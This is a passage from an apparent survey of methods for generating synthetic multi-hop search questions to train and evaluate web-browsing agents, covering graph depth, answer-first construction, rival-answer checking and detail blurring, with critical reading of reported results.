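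Their program gathers facts from Wikidata and from hyperlinks, then has a model look for further connections among the entities it already has. These connections create the cycles. The program cuts many smaller graphs from each large one and chooses answers by position, taking some from the ends of long chains and some from points where many links meet. Building a dense graph takes a lot of work, so reusing each one for many questions reduces the work per question.

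The finished questions are hard. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 40% of them, and people with 30 minutes to search solved 47%. Reviewers approved just over 85% of the 500 questions they checked, so faulty questions may explain some of the failures. Chu and colleagues report these figures only for the whole set and do not compare questions of treewidth 1 with those of treewidth 2, or questions with facts on two pages with those on six. They designed the questions on the assumption that these two measures predict failure, but the difficulty could equally come from obscure entities or vague wording.

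The training results cannot settle it either. The 30-billion-parameter REDSearcher agent reached 39.4% on BrowseComp after SFT and 42.1% after RL, but before SFT it had also gone through a long additional training stage with other kinds of synthetic data.

### Sampling many shapes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, raise a related objection to methods that start with an easy question and keep extending it: each extension adds something new at the edge, so the result is nearly always a tree. Their generator also explores outward from a seed entity, but it looks for links between entities it has already found, which produces a dense graph with many cycles.

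The first version of *WebSailor* tried to list every possible subgraph with a fixed number of links. A dense graph has far too many to list, so the new version collects connected subgraphs by random walk. It then uses the Weisfeiler-Leman test to remove any with the same shape as one it already has. This test relabels each node several times based on its neighbors' labels, then compares the final labels of two graphs. Graphs whose labels differ must have different shapes, but differently shaped graphs can also end up with matching labels, so the generator may occasionally discard a new shape. This reduces variety only slightly.

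Li and colleagues also vary which entity in a subgraph is the answer. They group the nodes by structural role, where two nodes have the same role if swapping them could leave the shape unchanged. In a chain of five entities, the two ends share a role, their two neighbors share another, and the middle entity has its own. A ring of five has only one role because every position is alike. The generator spreads its questions evenly over the roles. If the answer were always at the end of a chain, an agent would never have to find an entity from clues on both sides.

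The resulting agent scored 35.3% on BrowseComp after SFT and RL, compared with 12.0% for the largest agent from the first *WebSailor*. But the new agent also had a newer base model and four times the context window. When Li and colleagues limited it to the old window of 32,000 tokens, it scored about 16%. Most of the improvement depended on longer searches, though the limit may have lowered the score unfairly because the agent was trained with a larger window. No experiment compared questions from cyclic graphs with questions from trees, so the benefit of cycles is again an assumption.

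### Counting only the necessary steps

Treewidth and tree size describe the facts that a generator put into a question, but not whether an agent needs them. *GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into the graph. Its nodes are claims rather than entities, and each has a pointer to the passage that supports it. An arrow connects one claim to another only if removing the first would leave a solver unable to derive the second.

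An invented example is the question of which software release first stopped a program from losing records. The losses happen only when a cache is on, which points to the cache's new cleanup code. A particular change introduced that code, and release 2.4 removed the change. These four claims form a chain of three necessary steps. Adding details such as the date of the first complaint or the name of the person who made it does not lengthen the chain.

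Yang and colleagues calculate four quantities from the graph. Depth is the number of steps in the longest necessary chain that ends at the answer. Breadth is the number of necessary arrows that lead directly into the answer, and size is the number of claims. Information flow measures how much reasoning passes through intermediate claims:

c(G) = Σ (arrows into v × arrows out of v)², summed over all claims v

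Depth sets a question's difficulty. Easy questions have a depth of at most 3, medium ones 4 or 5, and hard ones at least 8. Depths 6 and 7 are unused, to keep medium and hard questions apart. Limits on breadth stop the generator from using many parallel facts in place of a long chain.

The generator starts with one or two claims from a cluster of related records and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a controlling model requests a specific search, such as one for the ticket that blocked an earlier ticket, and other models turn the results into an answer, a list of supporting claims and a draft question. Another model adds the new claims to the graph, keeping only the arrows that pass the deletion test. The program gives priority to additions that extend the longest chain. Once that chain is long enough, a selector extracts part of the graph with the requested depth, including every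 earlier claim that the answer depends on, and the final question comes from that part alone.

Ordinary code measures the depth, so a question can't count as hard just because a model rates it that way. Models still determine which arrows exist. A second model repeats the deletion test and merges differently worded versions of the same claim, which would otherwise make a chain look longer than it is.

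### Testing depth against real failures

Yang and colleagues generated questions in three domains: software issues from GitHub, internal notes from a particle physics experiment at CERN, and records of simulated cyberattacks. They ran three other generators on the same material. One was their own system without the graph, which simply prompted Claude Code for the desired difficulty. The others were WebShaper and TaskCraft, which makes tasks longer or wider. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted 20 questions from each generator at each difficulty level. It answered each question with a short report, which was scored from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of the expected claims it contained.

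| Generator | Domain | Depth (easy / medium / hard) | Agent's score (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADS | GitHub | 3.53 / 5.50 / 11.03 | 0.778 / 0.722 / 0.522 |
| GRADS | Physics | 3.47 / 4.83 / 10.82 | 0.715 / 0.450 / 0.374 |
| GRADS | Security | 2.57 / 4.17 / 9.10 | 0.725 / 0.671 / 0.559 |
| Claude Code prompt | GitHub | 3.25 / 4.35 / 5.45 | 0.661 / 0.540 / 0.576 |
| Claude Code prompt | Physics | 3.15 / 3.90 / 5.55 | 0.589 / 0.487 / 0.518 |
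| Claude Code prompt | Security | 1.75 / 3.30 / 5.15 | 0.758 / 0.685 / 0.723 |
| TaskCraft | GitHub | 1.20 / 1.80 / 2.55 | 1.000 / 0.950 / 0.950 |
| TaskCraft | Physics | 1.05 / 1.40 / 1.45 | 0.800 / 1.000 / 0.950 |
| TaskCraft | Security | 1.10 / 1.35 / 1.30 | 1.000 / 0.625 / 0.800 |
| WebShaper | GitHub | 2.80 / 2.30 / 2.35 | 0.624 / 0.752 / 0.654 |
| WebShaper | Physics | 1.35 / 1.40 / 1.20 | 0.938 / 0.988 / 1.000 |
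| WebShaper | Security | 1.50 / 1.45 / 1.85 | 0.789 / 0.758 / 0.834 |

GRADS was the only generator for which the agent's score fell at each higher level in every domain. Yang and colleagues also write that only GRADS produces deeper questions as the requested level rises, but their own figures show that the plain prompt also produced deeper questions at each level in all three domains. Its questions never came near a depth of 8, though, and its hard ones were no harder for the agent than its medium ones.

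The WebShaper result deserves some caution. This version made about three model calls per question, compared with 28 for GRADS, which suggests that it searched much less than Tao and colleagues' Expander was designed to. Depth also takes more calls, with hard GRADS questions averaging 40 and easy ones 17.5.

Across 335 GRADS questions, depth had a rank correlation of −0.45 with the agent's score, where −1 would mean that every deeper question got a lower score and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.39 for information flow, −0.38 for size, −0.17 for breadth and −0.38 for the number of separate records behind a question. This last measure is the closest thing to a test of Chu and colleagues' idea about dispersion, but it counts the records the generator used rather than the minimum needed to answer the question.

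These correlations are moderate, and Yang and colleagues estimate that depth explains 20 to 30% of the variation in scores. Depth also rises with size and information flow, so its separate effect is hard to isolate. The generator kept breadth low, so any effect of breadth would be harder to detect. The scoring may also contribute to depth's apparent effect, since an agent answering a deep question must report more intermediate conclusions and can lose credit for each one it omits.

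The order of difficulty did not depend on one solver. Like Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B did worse at each higher level in every domain, though their overall scores were much lower. This makes GRADS the best-supported of these measures, but only for three broad levels. Yang and colleagues describe the depth of any single question as approximate. They also concede that the same graph produces the questions and defines their difficulty, and that no person has checked the arrows. The deletion test applies only to the records in the graph, and an agent may find a quicker route through other records. For this reason, Deng and colleagues define difficulty by the route that takes the least work.

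### Training on GRADS questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by SFT, separately for each domain and generator. They used a program to reconstruct the trajectories from the evidence behind each answer, rather than collecting a teacher's free attempts, so each trajectory follows a direct path to the answer. They trained each model on only 55 to 65 trajectories, over six passes.

Training on GRADS questions raised the score from 0.232 to 0.339 in physics, from 0.115 to 0.284 on GitHub and from 0.141 to 0.445 in security. The best scores with any other generator's questions were 0.301, 0.184 and 0.297. The test questions appear to come from GRADS, which favors a model trained on the same kind of question. The lead in physics, 0.038, is also smaller than the 0.043 that Yang and colleagues treat as noise when they judge RL, but the leads in the other two domains are well above it.

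SFT also cut the number of tool calls sharply:

| Domain | Tool calls before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 16.35 | 10.30 | 8.29 |
| GitHub | 21.96 | 10.00 | 8.95 |
| Security | 23.02 | 5.50 | 5.30 |

In *DeepDive*, SFT raised the number of calls instead, partly because the untrained model there barely searched. Before SFT, Qwen3.5-4B kept searching and seldom finished. It gave a final answer in the required form on only 5 or 6% of questions, and it hit the 25-turn limit on 77% of security questions. After SFT, at least 95% of its attempts ended with an answer. Learning to stop probably accounts for some of the improvement in score, but it can't easily explain the lead over the other generators, since their trajectories also ended in answers.

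RL on another 240 questions per domain raised scores slightly, but by less than the noise. The clearer effect was another drop in tool calls, of 19.5% in physics. Yang and colleagues ran only 30 RL steps, so their evidence that deeper questions make better training data comes from SFT.

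## Starting from a known answer

A generator can also choose the answer before it collects any clues, as BrowseComp's human writers did. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints a BrowseComp question that asks for a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humor, and had a television show that aired between the 1960s and 1980s and ran for fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man.

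Someone who starts from Plastic Man can find all of these properties by reading about him, but a solver has no name to search for. Many characters are funny, and a search for the ascetics works only if some page describes them in similar words. So the solver has to gather candidates and check each one until one has every property. Liu and colleagues report that human annotators failed to solve more than half of BrowseComp's questions in two hours.

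Inverted construction starts with a known answer and builds a question around it, because this takes less effort than finding the answer from the question. K2-Horizon and OpenSeeker use a version of this method.

### What the method guarantees

The answer to an inverted question fits the clues because the writer took the clues from facts about it, provided the source was correct and the final wording is still true. Other answers may also fit, because the writer never checked other candidates.

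A rough calculation shows how easily a second answer can slip in. Suppose there are N other candidates, each clue fits a share p of them, and the k clues are independent of one another. The expected number of rivals is then

N · pᵏ

With 10,000 other characters and four clues that each fit one in ten, the expected number of rivals is 10,000 × 0.1⁴ = 1, and the chance of having none is about 37%. Two more clues of the same kind lower the expected number to 0.01. With four vaguer clues that each fit one character in five, it is 16. Real clues are rarely independent. A character known for his humor is more likely than most to break the fourth wall, so the second of these clues excludes fewer rivals than the formula assumes.

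The solver is no more likely to notice the problem. A few searches can confirm that Plastic Man has all four properties, but an agent that first finds a different character with all four has no reason to keep looking.

### Searching for a rival

Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, search for rival answers as part of writing the question. Their program first picks an answer from a knowledge graph. This must be an entity with a moderate number of links, enough documents about it, and other entities that lead to it. A language model reads the documents and compiles a profile of the answer's places, dates, numbers, categories and relations. The program then searches backward from the answer by following links and matching keywords, and a model selects four to eight intermediate entities for the reasoning chain.

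The clues come from a loop with three roles. The Generator writes two or three vague clues from the profile, and the Attacker searches for a different entity that satisfies all of them. If it finds one, the Analyzer adds a clue that rules it out, and the Attacker searches again.

In an invented example, the answer is a lighthouse, and the first clues are that it dates from the late nineteenth century and stands on an island with fewer than 500 inhabitants. The Attacker finds a different lighthouse that fits both clues, so the Analyzer adds that the designer of the intended lighthouse also built a railway station. The loop ends when the Attacker finds no other match and the question has a minimum number of clues, or after ten rounds.

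Adding a clue can never let in a new candidate. If C′ contains all the clues in C and at least one more, then

Ans(C′) ⊆ Ans(C)

where Ans is again the set of candidates that satisfy every clue. Zhu and colleagues argue that each new clue also excludes at least some of the rivals, so the set keeps shrinking. But it may not shrink to a single entity within ten rounds, and the loop can stop early because the Attacker overlooked a rival. Zhu and colleagues accordingly claim only "high-confidence" uniqueness.

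An overlooked rival may do little harm, because it harms RL only when the agent in training finds it, and a rival that the Attacker missed is probably hard for that agent to find too. A stronger agent or a better search tool could make such rivals easier to find. The loop may also make questions easier, since each clue added to exclude a rival gives the solver another place to start.

Zhu and colleagues' second generator explores the live web and builds an evidence graph before it writes a question. A separate agent attempts the question, and a third checks the facts and looks for other valid answers. When a question fails, the checker describes the fault so the generator can repair the question.

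The researchers then read 100 questions from their combined data and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than ten. Even a few mismatches are notable because inversion should prevent them, though not every question in the sample came from the answer-first loop. Zhu and colleagues describe the rest as valid, but reading a question and its answer can't show whether a search would turn up another answer that also fits.

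Their eight-billion-parameter agent was trained with SFT and then RL. It also learned from trajectories with explicit checking steps, and it checks its own answers during evaluation. Its benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the questions alone helped.

### Exploring first and rewriting afterward

In *WebExplorer*, a model finds the answer while exploring. The program gives it three example questions from BrowseComp and a seed entity from Wikipedia, which need not be the answer. The model searches and reads until it has enough material for a question, with no fixed rules about which links to follow. In one example, it started from Brazil's national football team and found a World Cup referee who was later chairman of an English club, then that club's victory in the 1976 FA Cup final. It wrote a question whose answer was the minute of the winning goal, the 83rd.

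From this point on, the answer stays fixed and only the question changes. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 86.6% of the first drafts correctly, so a model rewrites each question five times to make it harder. It removes the most revealing clues or makes them vaguer, and it can search for new facts as it does so. The first draft of the football question gives the goalscorer's age at death and names Manchester United as the losing team. The final version leaves out his age and calls the team a "First Division giant".

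Rewriting a question can break the match with its answer that inversion guarantees. In the first draft, the referee was the chairman of the winning club. In the final version, he "guided" the club to victory, which sounds like he was its manager. The reference answer is still the 83rd minute, but a solver who took the new wording literally would search for the referee among managers.

After the five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 67.1%, and its average number of tool-calling turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from questions that became faulty when rewritten. The increase in turns is better evidence of difficulty, although a faulty question can also prolong a search. The same model answered 35.0% of the original WebSailor questions and 12.2% of BrowseComp's, so the rewritten questions were still comparatively easy. Liu and colleagues consider this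 acceptable because most open models scored below 20% on BrowseComp at the time and would learn little from questions that hard.

Liu and colleagues produced about 40,000 questions and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples, the model scored 7.9% on BrowseComp. Reinforcement learning on about 12,000 examples raised the score to 15.7%, compared with 12.0% for the much larger WebSailor agent. During reinforcement learning, average tool calls rose from about 11 to more than 16. They also raised the turn limit from 50 to 100 during this stage, which may explain part of the gain. They did not train a second agent on the first drafts of the questions, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helped. The three examples in the prompt may also have made the questions resemble the test.

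### Writing from documents

A generator can also start from a document. In *TRACE*, a paper mainly about assigning credit to individual search calls in RL, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) pick an anchor document from a fixed collection and retrieve the documents most similar to it. A model then writes a question, its answer and a chain of reasoning together. This is inverted construction only in a loose sense, because it starts from evidence rather than a known answer.

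Each question follows one of five patterns. Some questions ask for the only entity that meets conditions from different documents. Others hide an entity's identity and ask for one of its attributes, which is in a second document. The remaining three patterns are counting, comparing, and tracing a work or product back to its creator or source. A program checks that the reasoning cites at least two sources, and a model rejects the question if one of those sources is unnecessary.

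A second model then receives the question and the documents, but not the answer, and must answer the question. If its answer differs from the original answer, the program discards the question. This check catches many errors, but it cannot detect another valid answer elsewhere in the collection, because the second model sees only the documents that the first one used.

Using two documents also doesn't ensure a long search. One of the printed questions starts from a job advertisement by a major Canadian airline and asks which company was recognized as a top small or medium employer. The agent pasted the whole question into the search tool. The results included the careers page of Air Georgian, the correct answer, and the agent needed to open only one page to confirm it.

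The questions nevertheless proved useful for RL without any SFT. Ordinary GRPO raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.2% to 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, and a 30-billion-parameter one from 8.4% to 36.4%. With the new way of assigning credit, they reached 35.6% and 42.6%. *WebSailor* had argued that SFT has to come first on hard questions, but these models earned enough rewards without it, perhaps because they were newer or the questions were easier. Gains were smaller on the live web, where GRPO raised the four-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score from 3.3% to 5.1%. All of these experiments trained on the same set of questions, so they cannot show whether this generator is better than others.

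The known answer can be a whole document. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) collects surveys, reviews and research reports in English and Chinese, then uses a model to infer a research question that each one would answer well. For example, given a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before answering, the model might write a request for an analysis of the technique's main methods, benchmarks and limitations.

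The document's date becomes the cutoff for the question, so an agent doesn't have to account for later findings. The question must not include the document's title, authors or other identifying details. An agent could still come across the document by searching for its topic.

Requiring a unique answer makes little sense for such questions, since two good surveys of the same topic can differ in almost every sentence. Inversion still establishes that at least one good answer exists, but a judge can no longer grade an attempt by comparing two short strings.

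The team also generate short-answer questions from evidence graphs, and they acknowledge that some of these do not have a unique answer. Their 27-billion-parameter agent scored 70.06% on BrowseComp after SFT and RL on data that also included questions modeled on real users' requests. The score therefore does not isolate the contribution of the questions recovered from reports.

### Writing the question first or last

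In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly. Their tasks are professional analyses in fields such as finance and law. Unlike search puzzles, these require the agent to interpret the evidence as well as find it. In one task, the agent must decide whether a 33% rise in a bank's allowance for loan losses means its loans have become riskier. It does not, because total lending grew by 39% over the same period and an acquisition changed the mix of loans.

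The VADE program first builds an analysis from quoted passages. A second agent is given the passages without the analysis's conclusions and has to reach the same ones. The program writes the question only if the two analyses agree.

For the comparison, Chen and colleagues had the questions for 20 cases written first, and an agent then searched the sources for answers. In 15 cases the answer appeared to pass verification, but five of these first needed corrections to details such as a threshold or the basis of a comparison. When the question was written last, only one of the same 20 cases needed such corrections. Their explanation is that a question written first tends to set requirements that the evidence may not support. This is plausible, but a difference of four cases out of 20 is weak evidence on its own.

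Reproducing an answer does not show that it is unique. In a banking task about a community program, an independent agent reached the intended answer from the selected evidence. But the question also allowed other sources, and one of them supported a different answer based on the amount for California. The hidden marking scheme rejected that answer. The second model in *TRACE* can also miss other supported answers in this way.

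Even so, hiding the answer from the checker makes a difference. Chen and colleagues collected 133 defects that independent reproduction had exposed and showed the faulty analyses, with their conclusions, to two language models in turn. The models missed 42 of the defects entirely. They did especially badly when the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such cases. An analysis that leads smoothly to its conclusion gives a reader little reason to think of a different one, and someone writing clues from a known answer is in much the same position. The test included only defects that reproduction had already found, so it does not measure how many reproduction misses.

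Building tasks this carefully is expensive. The median finance task took 24.4 million tokens, while InfoSeek's questions cost about a cent each. When the same model wrote the question, answer and marking scheme from the sources in a single pass, the reference answer had defects in 16 of 50 tasks, compared with 4 of 50 from VADE. This difference reflects the combined effect of VADE's checks and its order of writing.

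SFT on successful trajectories from 400 finance tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate on 75 held-out tasks from 6.7% to 21.3%. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on question-first tasks for comparison.

### Choosing what to ask about

Starting from a known answer lets the generator control which answers appear in the training data. A famous answer is easy to recall or guess, but a very obscure one may not have enough recorded properties to distinguish it from other entities. *SearchArt* tries to avoid both extremes when choosing seed entities for its short-answer questions. It favors entities with few links in a graph built from Wikipedia, then takes several random walks from each one to check that the surrounding graph is varied enough for a complex question. Quotas for each subject keep popular fields from dominating.

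The number of links is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and it is the same for every model. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (October 2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com measured familiarity separately for each teacher. They reasoned that a teacher already familiar with the entities behind a question will search less, which leaves the student with less to imitate.

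Their first measure asks the teacher to write down, without tools, what it confidently knows about an entity. The same model then gets a browser, splits its text into as many as eight claims and checks each one. The score is

familiarity = confirmed claims ÷ all claims

and it is zero if the teacher reports knowing nothing. To test the measure, the researchers took 300 questions for each of three teachers and scored the seed entity from which each question began. They then had the teachers answer the questions without tools.

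Kimi-K3 answered 81% of the questions correctly with the most familiar seeds (a score of at least 0.75) and 46% with the least familiar (below 0.25). GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered about 46% correctly with the most familiar seeds and 27 to 28% with the least familiar. Familiarity predicted correct answers only loosely, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

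Longer paths through the evidence graph did not reliably make questions harder to answer from memory. GLM-5.1 did better on questions from longer paths, possibly because a longer path is more likely to reach something well known.

Checking each claim took GLM-5.1 almost two minutes per entity, which is too slow for building large graphs. The researchers instead asked the model a single yes-or-no question, whether it had enough specific knowledge to answer detailed questions about the entity, and told it to answer no if in doubt. This took about five seconds per entity. It kept at least 94% of the entities with low familiarity scores and removed between 72% and 82% of those with high scores.

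The program asks the teacher whether it knows each seed entity and each candidate for the next hop, and continues only with those for which the answer is no. If none remain, that branch of the graph ends. The filter does not test the final answer itself, which may be a date or some other detail. Because the filter runs before a question is built, the program avoids building questions that would later fail a memory test.

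Each teacher then solved questions from filtered and unfiltered graphs, and the researchers trained students on equal numbers of its trajectories, using only SFT. The test set was 130 BrowseComp questions, and the student scores after SFT are averages over three runs.

| Teacher | Teacher's success rate (unfiltered / filtered) | Student before SFT | Student after unfiltered data | Student after filtered data |
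|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 76.9% / 64.9% | about 2.5% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% / 71.5% | about 2.5% | 25.9% | 32.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 96.4% / 95.4% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 63.6% |

Filtering added between 6.15 and 8.46 percentage points, or about 8 to 11 questions. The first two students, both based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, gained far more from SFT on unfiltered data than from filtering. For the third, a newer 27-billion-parameter model, the two gains were closer.

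The researchers caution that the filtered and unfiltered questions came from different graphs, so they may have differed in more than familiarity. GLM-5.1 also averaged 32 turns on the filtered questions and 24 on the unfiltered ones, so an equal number of trajectories gave the student more text to learn from. The filter is meant to produce longer searches, but a comparison with equal amounts of text would show whether their content matters as well as their length.

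Unlike most SFT projects, this one kept trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. About 35% of GLM-5.1's attempts on the filtered questions failed, yet training on that set produced the better student. Useful search behavior can apparently outweigh a wrong final answer, at least in SFT, where no reward depends on the answer.

Teachers also differ in which entities they are familiar with. Any two of the three agreed on 84% to 90% of nearly 6,000 entities, so a graph built for one teacher needs new screening before another can use it. Kimi-K3 screened 7,143 graphs built for other teachers, and the paths that passed yielded 5,411 more trajectories. Adding these to the original 2,200 raised its student's score from 63.6% to 66.4%, but that gain could be noise given how much the scores varied between runs.

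## Hiding names and blurring details

Obscure entities make an answer hard to recall, but an agent can still find it quickly if the question contains a name to search for. Obfuscation replaces names, dates and numbers with vaguer descriptions that are still true. For example, a hypothetical question about a little-known chemist's students takes one search if it names her. If it describes her only as a chemist who taught at a university founded by silk merchants, the agent has to find the university and then the chemist before it can look for her students.

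Deng and colleagues describe the effect in terms of the queries open to an agent. Let h be everything the agent has read so far, K(h) the names and values it contains, and Const(θ) the names and values that a query θ needs. The agent can then issue the queries in

Exec(h) = {θ : Const(θ) ⊆ K(h)}

At the start, h contains only the question. If the chemist's name is removed from the question, the agent can't make any query that needs the name until it finds it somewhere else.

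The formula describes an idealized solver with no knowledge of its own, but a real agent might guess who the chemist was. Search engines also accept descriptions, so a vague phrase blocks a query only if the engine can't match it to the right page.

### The operations

Most of the examples in this table come from Deng and colleagues. The first is invented.

| Operation | Before | After | Search it blocks |
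|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding an intermediate name | the museum that Lina Bo Bardi designed | the museum that the architect designed | the architect's name with "museum" |
| Describing an entity by its own facts | *The Emoji Movie* | a 2017 animated film set inside a phone's messaging app | the film's title |
| Generalizing a category | Harvard University | an Ivy League university in the United States | the university's name with any other clue |
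| Widening a date or number | 1863 | the second half of the nineteenth century | events, births or works of that year |
| Describing a value's form | September 9 | a date whose month and day use the same number | the date itself |
| Encoding a number arithmetically | 17,921 | a five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20 | the exact figure |
| Excluding by contrast | Canada | a country in North America that does not border Mexico | any query limited to Canada |

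In the first row, "the architect" gives the agent no information about the person beyond her profession. The agent has to identify her through her links to other things in the question, so this operation works only if those things are hard to find too.

A description made of an entity's own facts gives the agent more to search with, sometimes too much. The film example comes from *ORBIT* (Thakur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20,000 training questions. The full question asks for the film's running time, 86 minutes, and adds clues about the director's earlier sequels, a character with a malfunctioning face, a cast member from an acclaimed sitcom and the studio's later Oscar. An agent probably needs none of these clues, because the setting alone identifies the film, and searching for the setting works as well as searching for the hidden title.

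Deng and colleagues try to avoid this by having a model choose facts that reveal little on their own. For Marie Curie, "worked at a university in France" is suitable, but "won Nobel Prizes in two different scientific fields" identifies her immediately. Thousands of people fit the first fact, so the rest of the question has to narrow the answer down to her.

Descriptions can also be false. In work by Thakur and colleagues, the model that wrote the questions also searched the web to check whether each answer satisfied every clue, and only 61.5% of the drafts passed. This check does not rule out other answers that also satisfy the clues.

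The operations in the lower half of the table differ in how much information they remove. There are only eight Ivy League universities, so an agent can try each in turn. "The second half of the nineteenth century" covers 50 years. The clue about Mexico rules out three countries (the United States, Guatemala and Belize) and leaves about twenty. Deng and colleagues' other example of exclusion, "a weekday that is not Monday" for Wednesday, leaves four of the five weekdays.

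Arithmetic encoding can hide a number while keeping most of its information. An agent can't form a useful query from "a five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20", but once it has found a list of towns and their populations, it can quickly check each one against the clue. Fewer than one in a hundred five-digit numbers would pass. The encoding has to be specific, though. Another of Deng and colleagues' examples turns the age of 42 into "a multiple of six", which fits one age in six.

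### SailorFog-QA

Li and colleagues built the SailorFog-QA question set to train WebSailor. They wanted questions that leave an agent very uncertain about where to look, and they distinguish three levels of uncertainty. At the first level, the agent can answer from memory or with a single search, as in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. At the second, the agent starts out uncertain, but a clear series of lookups leads to the answer, as in most multi-hop questions. At the third, the uncertainty is high and no obvious series of steps would reduce it.

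Li and colleagues aimed SailorFog-QA at the third level. The levels are defined qualitatively, and the boundary between the upper two is loose. Li and colleagues place BrowseComp at the third level in one passage, but in another they group it with other benchmarks at the second or third.

Each question begins with a graph, which the program builds in five steps:

1. It queries Wikidata for rare entities, using a set of rules, and picks one as the seed.
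2. It collects facts about the seed with the search and page-reading tools.
3. It uses those facts to find related entities, then collects facts about them.
4. It chooses, partly by chance, whether to continue from a new entity or go back to an earlier one.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the graph has a set number of links.

Returning to an earlier entity adds branches to the graph, whereas a plain random walk would produce a single chain. WebSailor-V2, which builds denser graphs, also records the queries and URLs that led to each discovery.

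The program then samples part of the graph, writes a question about it and blurs the details. An exact date becomes a period, such as the early 2010s, and an exact quantity becomes a range, such as a market share below 1%. The program may also replace a name with its initial, as in "an institution whose founder's name starts with F". Like the arithmetic clue, the initial is a poor search term, but the agent can use it to rule out most of the candidates it finds.

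Before filtering out any easy questions, Li and colleagues measured difficulty by giving the questions to two reasoning models with browsing tools. The table shows the share each model answered correctly.

| Model | WebDancer's questions | SailorFog-QA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.2% | 47.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

SailorFog-QA was much harder than WebDancer's questions but easier than BrowseComp, whose creators had already removed the simple cases. Li and colleagues read through their questions and found that difficulty only partly explained the low scores. For some questions, more than one answer satisfied the blurred conditions, a weakness they also see in BrowseComp.

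They do guarantee that the reference answer satisfies every condition in the question. But the sample question about a South American piece of music has a Paris street as its printed answer, which makes even that guarantee look doubtful.

The number of tool calls is better evidence that the questions require searching, because Li and colleagues counted calls only in attempts that ended in the reference answer. More than half of the successful attempts on WebDancer's questions took two calls, and almost none took more than ten. Many successful attempts on SailorFog-QA took more than five, and some took over twenty, much like the attempts on BrowseComp.

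These counts still do not isolate the effect of blurring, because SailorFog-QA also used rare seed entities and more complex graphs. Isolating it would require giving an agent the same questions before and after their details were blurred. WebExplorer's rewriting comes closest to such a test, and it lengthened searches only modestly.

### What a vaguer date costs

An invented example shows how blurring can lower accuracy without making a question harder. It assumes that the clues are independent. The question asks for a composer who trained as a lawyer and later went blind. There are 10,000 other composers, of whom 2% trained as lawyers and 1.5% went blind, so

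10,000 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 3

other composers should match both clues. The question therefore also gives the composer's date of birth. An exact year fits 0.6% of the others, which reduces the expected number of other matches to 3 × 0.006 = 0.018. Suppose the generator widens the year to a half-century, as Deng and colleagues do with 1863. That fits 30% of the others, and the expected number is 0.9.

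If λ is the expected number of other matches, the chance that there are none is about e^(−λ). It falls from 98% to 41%.

The same assumptions give the score of a perfect agent, one that searches without error and stops at the first composer who fits every clue. If each match is equally likely to turn up first, the agent gives the reference answer with probability

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

| Date of birth | Others who fit the date | Expected other matches | Chance of a unique answer | Perfect agent's score |
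|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact year | 0.6% | 0.018 | 98% | 99% |
| Decade | 6% | 0.18 | 84% | 92% |
| Quarter-century | 15% | 0.45 | 64% | 81% |
| Half-century | 30% | 0.9 | 41% | 66% |

When such questions give only the half-century, even a perfect agent has a third of its answers marked wrong. In RL, those attempts would earn no reward even though the search was flawless. A drop in accuracy after blurring is therefore weak evidence that the questions have become harder.

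Generators also tend to blur several details at once, and the effects multiply. If "trained as a lawyer" became "trained for another profession", it might fit 10% of composers instead of 2%. Together with the half-century, this would raise the expected number of other matches to 4.5 and lower the chance of a unique answer to about 1%.

### Fuzzing in ASearcher and InfoAgent

Some generators add facts as they blur, which can offset the lost information. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu et al., 2025) describes ASearcher, a project for training search agents with RL. In ASearcher, an agent rewrites a simple question over many rounds. Each round, it chooses either injection, which looks up a fact about something in the question and adds it, or fuzzing, which makes a detail vaguer.

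One of their examples starts with "When was Michael P. Hein born?" Two injections replace Hein's name with a description of the person who, as County Executive of Ulster County, New York, permitted the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running between Kingston and Hurley. A round of fuzzing then changes the railroad's name to "a historic mountain railway".

The fuzzing does little here because the question still gives Hein's office and county and the years 2016 and 2018. An agent can look up who held the office and ignore the railway. In a second example, "1934" becomes "the early 1930s" and an American Legion post becomes "the veterans' organization's building", but the question still says the building is in Russellville, Arkansas, and on the National Register of Historic Places, so an agent can search for those details instead.

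Gao and colleagues recognize that fuzzing can make a question so vague that it has more than one answer. To check for this, they reuse a difficulty test in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B answers the question several times without tools. If its answers differ from the reference answer, the program checks whether any of them could also be valid. This catches well-known alternatives, but in the composer example it would work only if QwQ-32B happened to come up with the other blind lawyer. The Attacker in *Marco DeepResearch* searches for alternatives, so it has a better chance of finding an obscure one.

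The agent started from 14,107 seed questions and made an average of 6.3 injections and 3.2 fuzzes per question. Gao and colleagues then removed questions that QwQ-32B could answer from memory and kept up to three versions of each seed question. The 25,624 final questions average 4.27 injections and 2.10 fuzzes, which means many are versions from before the last round.

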